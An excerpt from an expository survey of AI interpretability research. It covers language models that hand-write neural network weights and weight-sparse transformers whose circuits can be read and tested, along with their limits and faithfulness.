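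Names can also mislead. The author reuses names from the residual stream for the hidden neurons of an MLP, and a commenter objected that they don't fit. For example, the hidden neuron called "yum" switches on when "apple" and "banana" are both present, then subtracts 1 from the residual stream's "yum" value so that two fruits don't count twice.

The author hoped to go "toe-to-toe" with a trained transformer of similar size, perhaps after several people-years of work. Another commenter replied that people have long tried to parse language with hand-designed rules, and that the consensus is some learning from data is necessary. This is a strong objection, because writing a rule as weights doesn't make it cover more sentences. The essay's grammar checker already took 1,800 lines to handle a couple of hundred sentences.

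### Language models that write weights

Language models have since greatly reduced this labour. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "weight-space programming" for having a language model read, edit or write another network's weights by reasoning about them, without training. GPT-6 Astra wrote a network that plays the video game Breakout in a single reply. The network averaged 517 points, against 25 for one trained by reinforcement learning, according to Maier (2026) in *Weight-Space Programming*. Maier points out that Astra had designed a program that works out where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, then turned that program into weights. He also notes that nobody had compared the network with the same program written as ordinary code.

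*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) compares Python programs and neural networks, both designed by language models, on 20 unpublished games. The four strongest models wrote programs that solved 97–100% of the test episodes and designed networks that solved 68–90%. In those networks, which Lehmann calls "programs in network form", 93% of the parameters were zero, and 90% of the rest were small integers or powers of two.

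Games have rules that a program can follow, but some tasks have no known algorithm. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of task in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote transformers for 13 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, and they got every test example right. On three of four language tasks, its transformers scored well above the baseline of always giving the most common answer. On the fourth, deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases, its transformer scored below that baseline.

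The models differed even more in size. Over repeated revisions, the algorithmic models shrank from about 3,400 parameters to about 200 on average, while the language models stayed near 190,000. The best sentiment classifier has a neuron for each of 1,515 hand-written word patterns. An attention layer detects an earlier word like "not" and flips any positive evidence that follows it, and the last layer adds everything up. Each part is easy to understand, but the long list of patterns can't be reduced to a short rule.

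To test readability, Mehta and colleagues had Claude describe each model in at most 200 words, then had a fresh session rebuild the model from the description. The rebuilt algorithmic models were perfect, and the language models lost only about 1.4 percentage points. But 200 words can't list 1,515 patterns, so the second session must have supplied most of its own. The rebuilt language models' predictions correlated at 0.74 with the originals', compared with 0.51 for models built without a description. Claude seems to have taken the method from the description and much of the content from what it already knew about English.

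### Science questions answered from a table

In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) asked whether a transformer is the right architecture for hand-written weights. Transformers became popular partly because they train well, which doesn't matter when the weights aren't trained.

Ok and Lee's main task was ARC, a set of school science questions with four options each. They gave Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ten questions each, with answers. The language models could run the models they wrote on practice questions they made up, but they couldn't fit weights to data. Ok and Lee then scored the written models on 3,530 unseen questions. In later rounds, the language model could revise the best model from the previous round, but it was given only that model's accuracy on a separate set of questions.

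They compared four kinds of model:

- 15 published architectures with 129 million to 2.6 billion parameters, mostly transformers, which started with random weights for the language model to overwrite
- a small two-layer transformer in which the language model set every weight
- a model of the language model's own design
- a table-based design by Ok and Lee, which the language model filled in

When free to choose, all three language models wrote facts as lines of text and turned each line into a row or entry of a sparse table. Claude's first table has 4,288 facts and a column for each of 3,368 concepts. Related forms such as "bird" and "birds" share a column. Each row has about seven nonzero entries, so the table is about 99.8% zeros.

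For each option, the model looks for the fact that best connects it to the question. In simplified form:

score = (question concepts in the fact) × (option concepts in the fact)

One test question is which adaptation helps a bird fly. Claude had written the fact "Hollow bones make birds light so they can fly". It shares "bird" and "fly" with the question and "hollow" and "bones" with the right option, so it scores 2 × 2 = 4. A fact about birds' feet that didn't mention flying would give the option "larger feet" a score of 1 × 1 = 1. The real model gives rarer concepts more weight, and in it the hollow bones fact scored 70, while the best facts for the other options scored between 13 and 22.

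| Accuracy on ARC | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published architectures (average) | 43.1% | 35.0% | 34.4% |
| Two-layer transformer | 36.1% | 36.3% | 32.6% |
| Own design, first round | 50.8% | 44.6% | 42.7% |
| Own design, last round | 54.4% | 47.4% | 46.2% |
| Ok and Lee's design, last round | 52.4% | 45.6% | 47.4% |

Guessing gets 25%. Training from random weights on 3,358 ARC questions got at most about 33%, so the written tables did much better. But a pretrained language model with 752 million parameters reached 82% after further training on the same questions.

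### What the table adds to the sentences

The text alone accounts for most of the tables' accuracy. Ok and Lee ran BM25, a standard keyword search, over the text that each language model wrote. For Claude's last-round designs, the search averaged 48.4% accuracy and the tables 54.1%. The other two language models' tables scored only about one to four points higher than the search.

Claude's two-layer transformers scored 36.1%, below the search's 44.1%, even though they contained the same kind of facts. Ok and Lee suspect that overlapping vectors interfered with each other. In a related task that required written answers, Claude's transformer represented about 2,800 answer words in only 58 dimensions. This superposition, in weights that nobody trained, lowered the score on Claude's own practice questions from 0.37 to about 0.25.

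Ok and Lee also removed single lines of text and rebuilt the models. In Claude's own designs, removing a line changed fewer than one of the 3,530 answers on average. The average was about five in one of its transformers and about 1,350 in another. The second transformer's build script took every word's vector from one sequence of random numbers, so deleting a line changed nearly all the vectors. All of these weights are hand-designed, but only the tables store each fact in its own place.

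The tables don't seem to depend on memorised test questions. Claude's text overlapped with 1.6% of the test questions and with 1.5% of the training questions it hadn't seen, and deleting the overlapping lines lowered accuracy from 50.8% to 50.6%. Ok and Lee can't rule out that the language models chose tables because keyword search is a familiar way to tackle ARC.

Adding more facts alone wouldn't be enough for the tables to catch up with pretrained models. Claude's best table got 63% on the easier ARC questions but only 38% on the harder ones. For 45% of the harder questions, the first table had a fact linking the question to the right answer, but a fact for a wrong option scored higher. The tables match words and don't chain facts together.

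### A word weight and a pixel weight

Ok and Lee conclude that "writing requires naming what each weight means", which is possible for words but not for pixels. They tested text on AG News, which involves sorting articles into four topics. Claude saw only the topic names and a list of 2,000 common words, not the articles. Its simplest network classified 84.5% of articles correctly, and nearly all of the network's 8,012 parameters connect one word to one topic.

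Suppose three of the words have these weights:

| Word | Sports | Business |
|---|---|---|
| coach | 2 | 0 |
| shares | 0 | 2 |
| profit | 0 | 3 |

With hand-chosen word weights, "Coach sells shares at a profit" scores 2 for sports and 5 for business. Anyone who speaks English can choose and explain weights like these.

CIFAR-10 is a set of small photos of ten kinds of object. Each photo is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a weight of 2 connects the red value of a central pixel to "truck". If a red truck gives that pixel a value of 0.9, the weight adds 1.8 to the score for "truck". But a red car can add the same 1.8, and a blue truck with a red value of 0.1 adds only 0.2. If the red truck is further to the left, the pixel may show grass instead. The weight has no meaning by itself, and its best value depends on thousands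 of other weights.

Claude's networks reached 21–28% accuracy on CIFAR-10 across eight architectures, compared with 10% for guessing. Letting Claude see 192 labelled images of each class made little difference. Gradient descent with 45,000 labelled images reached 49–71% in the same architectures.

Accuracy rose to 96.1% when Claude worked with the output of DINOv2, a trained image model, instead of pixels. Ok and Lee sorted DINOv2's descriptions of image patches into 256 groups. Claude looked at five images for each group, named the objects in them and filled in a table connecting groups to classes. Gradient descent reached about the same accuracy using the same groups and only 100 labels, so most of the accuracy comes from DINOv2. A reader can interpret every weight in the table, but would still have to interpret DINOv2's trained weights to know how it recognises objects.

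However, pixel weights can have meaning as part of a pattern. A commenter on *Hard-Coding Neural Computation* mentions that Chris Olah replaced the curve-detecting neurons in a trained image network with handwritten ones. The handwritten neurons recovered about 60% of the accuracy that the network lost when he removed the originals.

Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, had Claude Fable 5.2 set all 5,994 weights of a network that reads handwritten digits. The network used detectors for features such as lines, loops and corners, and got 88–91% of digits right in three runs. Claude was helped by seeing its results on 10,000 training images after each of 50 attempts, which Ok and Lee didn't allow. Digits are also easier to describe than frogs because they have only a few strokes.

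Mehta and colleagues found a similar limit when Gemini 4 Carbon wrote image features for predicting brain activity. Its filters for edges, colour contrast and curvature matched AlexNet, a trained image network, at predicting activity in early visual areas. In higher areas, which respond to more complex content, the filters' predictions had a correlation of 0.32 with the recorded activity, compared with 0.39 for AlexNet. Mehta and colleagues describe programming deep hierarchies without training as an open problem.

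The difficulty in writing an image classifier by hand lies less in handling pixels than in the steps that follow. A designer can name an edge filter but not all the combinations of edges that make up a frog. Five of the eight architectures in Ok and Lee's CIFAR-10 test had named colour and edge filters, and none scored above 28%.

### Training from written weights

One compromise is to write the features one can name by hand and then train the network. Ok and Lee tried this on AG News with 100 labelled articles. Networks that started from written weights reached up to 84.7%, while those that started from random weights reached at most 63.6%. Most of that advantage existed before training, since the best written network already scored 84.5%. With 10,000 articles, the simplest network reached about 87% from either starting point.

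Nobody seems to have measured whether written weights stay readable after such training. Ok and Lee report only accuracy. *Hard-Coding Neural Computation* had included a guess that training from hand-set weights wouldn't really help with interpretability.

Whether hand-written weights stay interpretable after training probably depends on the architecture. In the simplest AG News network, each weight connects one word to one topic whatever its value, so a reader would always know what the weight is for. In a transformer, training can change what the hidden coordinates represent, as it did in the compressed Tracr sorting program.

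Lehmann's game-playing networks provide the closest evidence, but it concerns whether the weights still work, not whether people can read them. In one fixed architecture, standard reinforcement learning reduced the success rate of written networks from 50% to 1%. Random noise about a ten-millionth the size of a typical weight cut it from 51% to 31%. When Lehmann added the noise to the nonzero weights alone, the rate fell only to 45%, so most of the damage came from changes to the zeros. A reader who rounded off the noise would see the original design and could easily miss that the network no longer worked properly. The AG News networks survived training, so not all written weights are this fragile.

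One way to keep training from changing written weights is to freeze them. *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write* (Kim) describes a language model in which tables of text statistics make up 97% of the stored weights. A program written by a language model fills in the tables, and training changes only a separate network of 103 million parameters that reads them. The tables keep their meaning, but the network that determines how they are used is an ordinary trained transformer.

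Researchers could test readability directly with existing methods, either by repeating Mehta and colleagues' 200-word test before and after training or by checking whether the weights for a written fact still affect only the questions about that fact.

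## Language models trained to have mostly zero weights

Training can find features that nobody can name, but it usually spreads them over many weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether trained weights can be as readable as designed ones if nearly all the weights have to be zero. They used small language models that write Python code.

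### Keeping only the largest weights

The models are transformers much like GPT-2, and most have eight layers and 2,048 residual coordinates. At each training step, an ordinary optimiser adjusts all the weights. The training procedure then keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose a matrix has four weights and only two may be nonzero. If an update leaves them at 0.80, −0.50, 0.03 and 0.02, the last two are set to zero. They still receive updates, so they can become nonzero again. If the second weight later shrinks to −0.02 and an update moves the third from 0 to 0.03, the third keeps its value and the second is set to zero.

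The matrices start out dense, and the share of nonzero weights usually falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero by the end. At that rate, a neuron reads about four of the 4,000 coordinates available to it.

Like the rounding in ternary models, this rule doesn't depend on what a weight means, but it favors using individual coordinates. A dense model's residual stream can be rotated without penalty, but here a rotation would fill in the zeros and break the limit. A concept spread over 50 coordinates would also take 50 weights to read, so keeping it in one or two leaves more of the allowed nonzero weights for other uses.

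Gao and colleagues also made choices that a designer of readable weights might make. They used RMSNorm because LayerNorm's mean subtraction would turn zeros into other numbers. In most places in the network, they let only a quarter of the activations be nonzero. They added one dense table, which lists how likely each of the 2,048 tokens in the vocabulary is to follow any given token. The table has about 4.2 million entries, but each has a plain meaning. With the table, the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

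### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one, it closes a string with a single or a double quote. In others, it predicts whether a line ends in a colon, or copies a variable name after an equals sign.

For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the model that could do it. They defined a node as a single neuron, a single entry in a head's query, key or value vector, or a point where a layer reads or writes one residual coordinate. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

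The search gives each node a number between −1 and 1. If the number is positive, the node stays in the circuit. Otherwise the search replaces the node's activation with its average over the training text, which is called mean ablation. The same nodes stay or go for every prompt and every token. To learn these on-off choices, the search uses an approximation like the straight-through estimator in ternary training. It minimises

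task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c is the price of a node. The search starts with a price of 0.0001, so removing 100 nodes is worthwhile if it raises the loss by less than 0.01. Gao and colleagues then tuned the price and other settings for each model and task. Their usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

A popular alternative is to swap activations between two prompts, as in InterpBench, but this misses information that the prompts share. For example, in a task about a variable's type, both prompts use the same variable name, so swapping activations would have no effect on the part of the circuit that copies the name. Replacing that part with its average does have an effect.

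At equal task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted its training text equally well. Removing only a sparse circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

Part of the 16-fold difference probably comes from measuring circuit size in edges. In a dense model, every neuron in a circuit has an edge to every residual coordinate that the circuit reads in that layer. The sparse circuit does have fewer connections to check, but the sparse model doesn't necessarily use 16 times fewer neurons.

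After pruning, Gao and colleagues also had to rescale and shift the circuits' output scores, and they say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. Mean ablation is a fairly lenient test. A stricter test would let a supposedly irrelevant node take any value it has in the training text, and early results suggested that this is much harder for the circuits to pass. The next section covers Drori's later evidence that such circuits can misrepresent the model.

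When Gao and colleagues widened a model but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it predicted text better and had smaller circuits. Reducing the number of nonzero weights in a model of fixed size made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Training on more text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

### The quote-closing circuit

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine edges, few enough that a reader can follow it like a hand-designed circuit. The opening quote is part of a token that also includes a bracket, either `("` or `('`. In `print("hello`, for example, the token is `("`.

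1. **Detect the quote.** Two neurons in the first MLP write to two residual coordinates. Coordinate 985 is positive at both `("` and `('`, so it marks an opening quote of either type. Coordinate 460 is positive at `("` and negative at `('`, so it records the type.
2. **Find it again.** A head in a later attention layer uses coordinate 985 as its key. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the last token attends to the opening quote.
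3. **Copy the type.** The head uses coordinate 460 as its value. If the result is positive, the model writes `")`. If it is negative, the model writes `')`.

With simplified numbers and a query of 10, the head's calculation looks like this:

| Token | Coordinate 985 | Coordinate 460 | Score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0 | 0 | almost 0 |
| `("` | 1 | 1 | 10 | 99.99% |
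| `hello` | 0 | 0 | 0 | almost 0 |

The head outputs about 1, so the model closes the string with a double quote. If the string had started with `('`, the score would still be 10 but the output would be about −1. A reader can also predict the effect of changing a weight. Flipping the sign of the weight that carries coordinate 460 into the head should make the model choose the wrong quote every time.

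The two-digit adder has the same structure, with a position marker that directs the attention and a separate coordinate that holds the digit to copy. But nobody assigned coordinates 985 and 460 their meanings, so Gao and colleagues had to work them out from the activations and check them by changing activations by hand. This took about a day for each of the three circuits they studied closely, which they had picked because they looked simple.

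The description also slightly simplifies the model. When Gao and colleagues replaced the query with a true constant throughout the training text, the loss rose by 0.000026 per token. Removing the query raised it by 0.000147, so the constant accounts for most, but not all, of the query's effect on the loss.

The researchers are confident of the mechanism only for inputs like those in the task. On the training text as a whole, only some of the circuit's nodes respond to exactly one thing. The simplified version above would also have trouble if the code contained an earlier string with the other type of quote, because both quotes would score 10 and their values of 1 and −1 would cancel.

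### Counting brackets with an average

Another task is closing a list in Python. A flat list such as `[1, 2` needs one closing bracket, and the last row of a nested list such as `[[1, 2` needs two. The circuit Gao and colleagues found averages over the tokens so far, as the first layer of Yao and colleagues' bracket design does.

The embedding of `[` writes to three residual coordinates. A head in layer 2 adds these up to get a signal that is on at every opening bracket. The head attends almost evenly to all the text, so it writes the average of this signal, roughly the share of tokens that are opening brackets, to coordinate 1249. Gao and colleagues describe the circuit as counting only opening brackets, whereas Yao and colleagues' design also subtracts closing ones.

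A head in layer 4 then turns the average into a yes-or-no answer. The head computes its query from coordinate 1249 and has an attention sink, an extra entry with a fixed score and nothing to copy. When the query is small, the sink takes most of the attention and the head outputs almost nothing. A large query makes the head attend to the real tokens instead and write a signal for `]]`. The start marker in Tracr's counting program, which has a fixed score of 50, has a similar function.

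Suppose the head multiplies the average by 100 to get its score for each real token, and the sink's score is 15. These are made-up numbers, but they show how the threshold works:

| Code so far | Opening brackets | Average | Score | Attention on real tokens | Model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list, 10 tokens | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 6% | `]` |
| Nested list, 10 tokens | 2 | 0.2 | 20 | 99.9% | `]]` |
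| Nested list, 20 tokens | 2 | 0.1 | 10 | 12% | `]` |
| Stray bracket, then flat list, 10 tokens | 2 | 0.2 | 20 | 99.9% | `]]` |

The last two answers are wrong. In the third row, the list is longer but has no additional opening brackets, so the average falls below the threshold. In the fourth row, an unmatched bracket earlier in the text raises the average above the threshold.

Gao and colleagues predicted both failures from the circuit and then found them in the model. A code comment with unmatched opening brackets made the model close a flat list with two brackets. On long nested lists, the unpruned model wrote only one closing bracket, and the size of coordinate 1249 closely tracked when it made this error. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so the weakness isn't specific to sparse weights.

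This is stronger evidence than a good score on the task, because someone who had only memorised the model's correct answers would have had no reason to expect either mistake. N8python's adder allows the same kind of prediction, but its designer already knew the mechanism.

Gao and colleagues simplified this circuit by hand. The attention in layer 3 mostly amplifies the signal from layer 2, so they removed that attention and scaled up layer 2's signal instead. To check this change, they replaced layer 3's contribution to coordinate 1249 with a multiple of layer 2's. The loss on the training text rose by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they removed the contribution. They warn that careless rescaling of this kind can hide superposition.

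### Connections outside the circuit

A circuit diagram shows only the edges that matter for one task. The main parts of the quote-closing circuit (two neurons, a query-key channel and a value channel) have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 connect these parts to the rest of the model. Gao and colleagues think 41 is few enough that someone could find this circuit from the weights alone, without knowing the task.

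The bracket circuit would be much harder to find that way. Its diagram has seven nodes and four edges, but the six channels involved have 283 edges, and the attention channels and neurons left out as redundant have another 1,217.

The third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string, which determines whether the model later writes `.add` or `+=`. When the code says `current = set()`, one head copies the name `current` to the token for `set()`. When the name appears again, another head uses it to find that token and copies the type from there. The seven attention channels that do this have 100 edges in total. Gao and colleagues say this circuit, too, may be difficult to understand without examples of the task.

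Every nonzero weight in a Tracr-compiled model helps implement the one program the compiler was given. A sparse language model performs many tasks at once, so a reader who finds 41 edges still has to work out which ones serve the same task.

### Testing one weight at a time

A weight with a clear role in one task may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore started from single weights instead of tasks. For each sampled weight, they asked whether a short rule could describe when it matters anywhere in text like the model's training data.

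They set the weight to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed at each token. They then gave the most affected passages to a language model, usually Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. A rule might be "the current token is `import` or `from`".

To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and restored it only where the rule is true. If the rule is right, this should undo nearly all the damage:

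recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored where the rule is true − normal loss) / damage

Here the damage is the rise in loss when the weight is removed everywhere. The inverse has the same formula, but with the weight restored only where the rule is false. The inverse should be close to zero.

For example, suppose the model's normal loss is 2.0000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.0010, so the damage is 0.0010. Restoring the weight where the rule is true brings the loss down to 2.0001, and restoring it everywhere else brings it down only to 2.0008:

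recovery = 1 − 0.0001 / 0.0010 = 0.9

inverse = 1 − 0.0008 / 0.0010 = 0.2

The rule's score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse. Here those are 0.9 and 0.8, so the score is 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.75. A rule that is always true would get a perfect score without explaining anything, so a rule may be true for at most half of the tokens. A rule that picked half the tokens at random would score about 0.5.

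A rule could still fit the passages it came from by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cut their text into 12 slices, used the first to write and choose the rules, and tested them on the others. In the strictest version of this test, a weight counts as interpretable only if its rule's average score over ten new slices is at least 0.75 and reliably exceeds the score they would expect for an uninterpretable weight.

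They applied this to one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, to a sparse and a dense model that Drori had trained on short stories, and to Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. The table gives the share of nonzero MLP weights that passed:

| Model | Same text | One new slice | Ten new slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
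| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's pair of models gives the fairest comparison because both have the same architecture and training text. Sparse training raised the strict pass rate from 1.5% to 9.6%. Changing which language model wrote the rules shifted the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the four models being compared always ranked in the same order.

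According to the paper's abstract, 12 to 31% of a sparse model's weights have such a description, but that range doesn't match any column. In the two sparse models, the rates are 21–37% on the same text, 17–35% on one new slice and about 10–15% on ten. The last column is the safest to rely on, because the looser tests count many rules for Pythia that fail on other text.

So even in the sparse models, about 85 to 90% of the nonzero weights fail the strict test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim include the zeros when they conclude that the great majority of the parameters have an explanation. Drori's sparse model is about 98% zeros, so out of 1,000 weights, about 980 are zero and only about two of the other 20 pass.

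Weights that meet the strict standard tend to be more important. Among weights whose removal changes a sparse model's loss by at least 0.0001, about a quarter meet it. Many others have effects too small to measure reliably.

Some failures also occur because the rules can use only nearby tokens. One weight in the quote-closing circuit makes the model less likely to close a string too early. A rule based on the current token alone scored −0.98, because a quote mark looks the same at either end of a string. A rule that also used the previous eight tokens scored 0.83. A weight that depends on the meaning of a whole sentence would fail the test even if a person could explain it easily.

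Passing the test doesn't make a rule a full explanation either. The rule about `import` and `from`, which describes a real weight in Gao and colleagues' model, had a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%. It shows where the weight matters, but not what the neuron does with the input or how that affects the next word.

Still, individual weights can reveal details that are not visible in a neuron's activation. One neuron in Drori's sparse model seems to detect verbs of speech, such as "whispered". Of its 86 nonzero input weights, some raise its activation at speech verbs and others lower it at similar words such as "thought" and "believed". A neuron in Gao and colleagues' model that responds to numbers has only nine nonzero input weights, including separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

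### What sparse training costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. A graphics chip gets most of its computing power from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these units can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Zeros scattered through a matrix don't leave whole blocks empty, so the fast units can't skip them.

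Training is also inefficient because the optimiser has to calculate updates for all the zero weights, any of which might become one of the largest after the next update. Many neurons also become inactive on every input, which wastes more computation. Better software and training methods could reduce these inefficiencies, but Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

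They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In the more complex circuits, some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models. Wider models might fix this, or a little superposition might be useful. Some nodes also carry information in the size of their activation, so knowing whether they are on isn't enough. For example, one node in the bracket task has different activation levels for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

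These drawbacks rule out the method for the most capable models. In the LessWrong post announcing the work, leogao (2025), the paper's first author, set a smaller goal of training a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He hopes that understanding even one such model would help develop a general theory of cognition.

### Bridges to dense models

A sparse model can also be used to explain an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense model and connected them with bridges. Before each attention layer and each MLP, one part of a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's coordinates, and another part translates them back.

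Even if the translation is accurate, the sparse model could represent the same information as the dense model but process it differently. Training therefore also uses hybrids of the two models. Each hybrid runs one model up to some layer, translates its activations, and runs the other model's remaining layers on them. The hybrid's final predictions should match the dense model's.

Gao and colleagues tested whether changing one sparse coordinate has the expected effect on the dense model. They gave both models a string that began with a double quote and worked out how the sparse model's quote-type coordinate would change if the quote were single. They translated that change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations, which made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quote.

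A second test used `while True`, which needs a colon after it, and `return True`, which needs a new line. Changing a coordinate that separates the two made the dense model more likely to put a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker.

Both results suggest that the sparse coordinates correspond to something the dense model uses. But each test changed only one coordinate, so the results don't show that the dense model has the same circuits. The models had only four layers, and Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary.

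### Sparse weights at the size of GPT-2

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated sparse training with a model the size of GPT-2 Small, leaving 26.77 million nonzero weights. They looked for circuits for four tasks. The evidence supported the circuits for choosing a larger number and choosing the right pronoun. The other two tasks were completing a function's documentation and the one with John and Mary at the store. On these, removing the supposed circuit hardly affected the model's performance or even improved it, so the circuit wasn't necessary.

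This result shows that a moderate share of zero weights doesn't guarantee clean circuits. It isn't a clean test of Gao and colleagues' method at a larger scale, because only about 68% of the weights were zero, compared with up to 99.9% in the original work, and the activations weren't sparse.

Yan and colleagues instead start from a trained dense model and approximate each weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Each column of A, together with the matching row of B, forms a unit that reads a few coordinates and writes to a few others. As in parameter decomposition, the units come from the trained model's own weights, but each unit also has few connections.

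To test whether the zeros were responsible, Yan and colleagues compared this with two exact ways of splitting a matrix from GPT-2 into dense factors. Both needed more edges to reproduce the same behaviour, so splitting the matrix wasn't enough alone. In a circuit for comparing numbers, four of the six units they examined responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two responded to grammar or names.

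The method also needs much less training text than sparse training. Yan and colleagues used 20.6 million tokens to replace all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, compared with 2.9 billion for their sparse model. The two ended up with almost the same loss, 3.44 and 3.45, and the replacement's circuits worked on all four tasks. Reaching that loss took some further training to predict text rather than to match the original GPT-2, so the replacement may compute some things differently. In larger models, up to Qwen3.5-27B, they replaced only one matrix at a time.

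### Sparse activations and sparse attention

Limiting activations instead of weights can also produce neurons with clear meanings. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. They kept its weights dense but let only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP be active at a time.

A language model described what each of 100 neurons in the sparse model responds to, then used the description to pick out new passages that activate the neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss, 66.7% for a dense model with the same number of neurons, and 50% for random guessing.

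The circuits also have few neurons. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model needs 11 neurons to keep 95% of the probability it gives to "eat". Some respond to words in the prompt, one responds to hunger, and others make verbs such as "eat" more likely. Across 15 other prompts, the median was 12 neurons.

But these neurons have far more connections than those in the quote-closing circuit. Each can read from 256 residual coordinates and write to 256, so 11 neurons have 5,632 weights between them. Sparse activations make it easier to say what a neuron responds to, and sparse weights make it easier to trace how it gets its value. Gao and colleagues combined the two and found that some activation sparsity helps, but too much worsens the trade-off between ability and circuit size.

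Training can also make attention sparse, so that each token draws on very few others. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this by giving existing models extra training. In OLMo-7B, which has seven billion parameters, only 0.44% of the links between tokens remained, while the loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29. Circuits for specific tasks had up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components. This method works on a far larger model than sparse weight training does, but each component is still a whole attention head or MLP with dense weights.

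In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that neurons in dense models are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. Their claim is consistent with the small neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found in Llama. Neurons that Shone and Dunlap selected from existing models detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. This lets researchers monitor a model with far fewer resources, but it doesn't explain the dense weights that connect the model's neurons.

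According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team has also become less focused on its long-held aim of fully understanding models' mechanisms, and now concentrates more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

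## Whether smaller circuits mean simpler computation

A small circuit is useful only if it accurately describes how the model works. Gao and colleagues used circuit size, counted in edges, as their main measure of interpretability, and their sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) also found small circuits in sparse language models, but showed that they can misrepresent how the model works. *Sparse but not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) reports that removing most of the weights from trained image classifiers produced circuits with far fewer connections but slightly more nodes.

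### A replication with short stories

Drori trained two-layer transformers on simple stories, closely following Gao and colleagues' method. The dense model had 128 residual coordinates and 1.4 million weights. The three sparse models were much wider, with 1,024 to 4,096 coordinates, but only 1 in 64, 1 in 200 or 1 in 500 of their weights were nonzero, leaving each with 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights.

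The models had three tasks:

- Choose a pronoun that matches a name. "When leo ran to the beach," should continue with "he".
- Choose a pronoun that matches the first of two names, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". This is a simplified version of the John and Mary task.
- End a sentence with a question mark or a full stop. "Why do you want that key" needs a question mark, and "that is why I want the key" doesn't.

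On the first two tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the third, only two did, and by a smaller margin. Drori measured circuit size in nodes, so the advantage of sparse models doesn't depend entirely on counting edges.

The circuits also looked readable. In the question circuit, one head gives positive values to words such as "why" and "do" and negative values to pronouns, and it attends more to earlier words. If the earlier of two words gets 60% of the attention and the later one 40%, with values of 1 for "do" and −1 for "you", the head outputs 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for "do you" and −0.2 for "you do", so the sign shows whether the sentence is a question.

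### Where the circuits differ from the model

Drori then invented a nonsense task. After a sentence about a man, the next word had to be "is", and after one about a woman, it had to be "when". No circuit for this task should exist, yet the search found one of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The nonsense task was harder than the real pronoun task, which needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

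Choosing which nodes to delete is itself a kind of training. The search never changes a weight, but it tries many combinations of nodes and keeps one that gives the required answers. Wen and colleagues' theorem about pruning random transformers is an extreme case of this, and Drori cites earlier work in which masking parts of an untrained vision network produced good classifiers.

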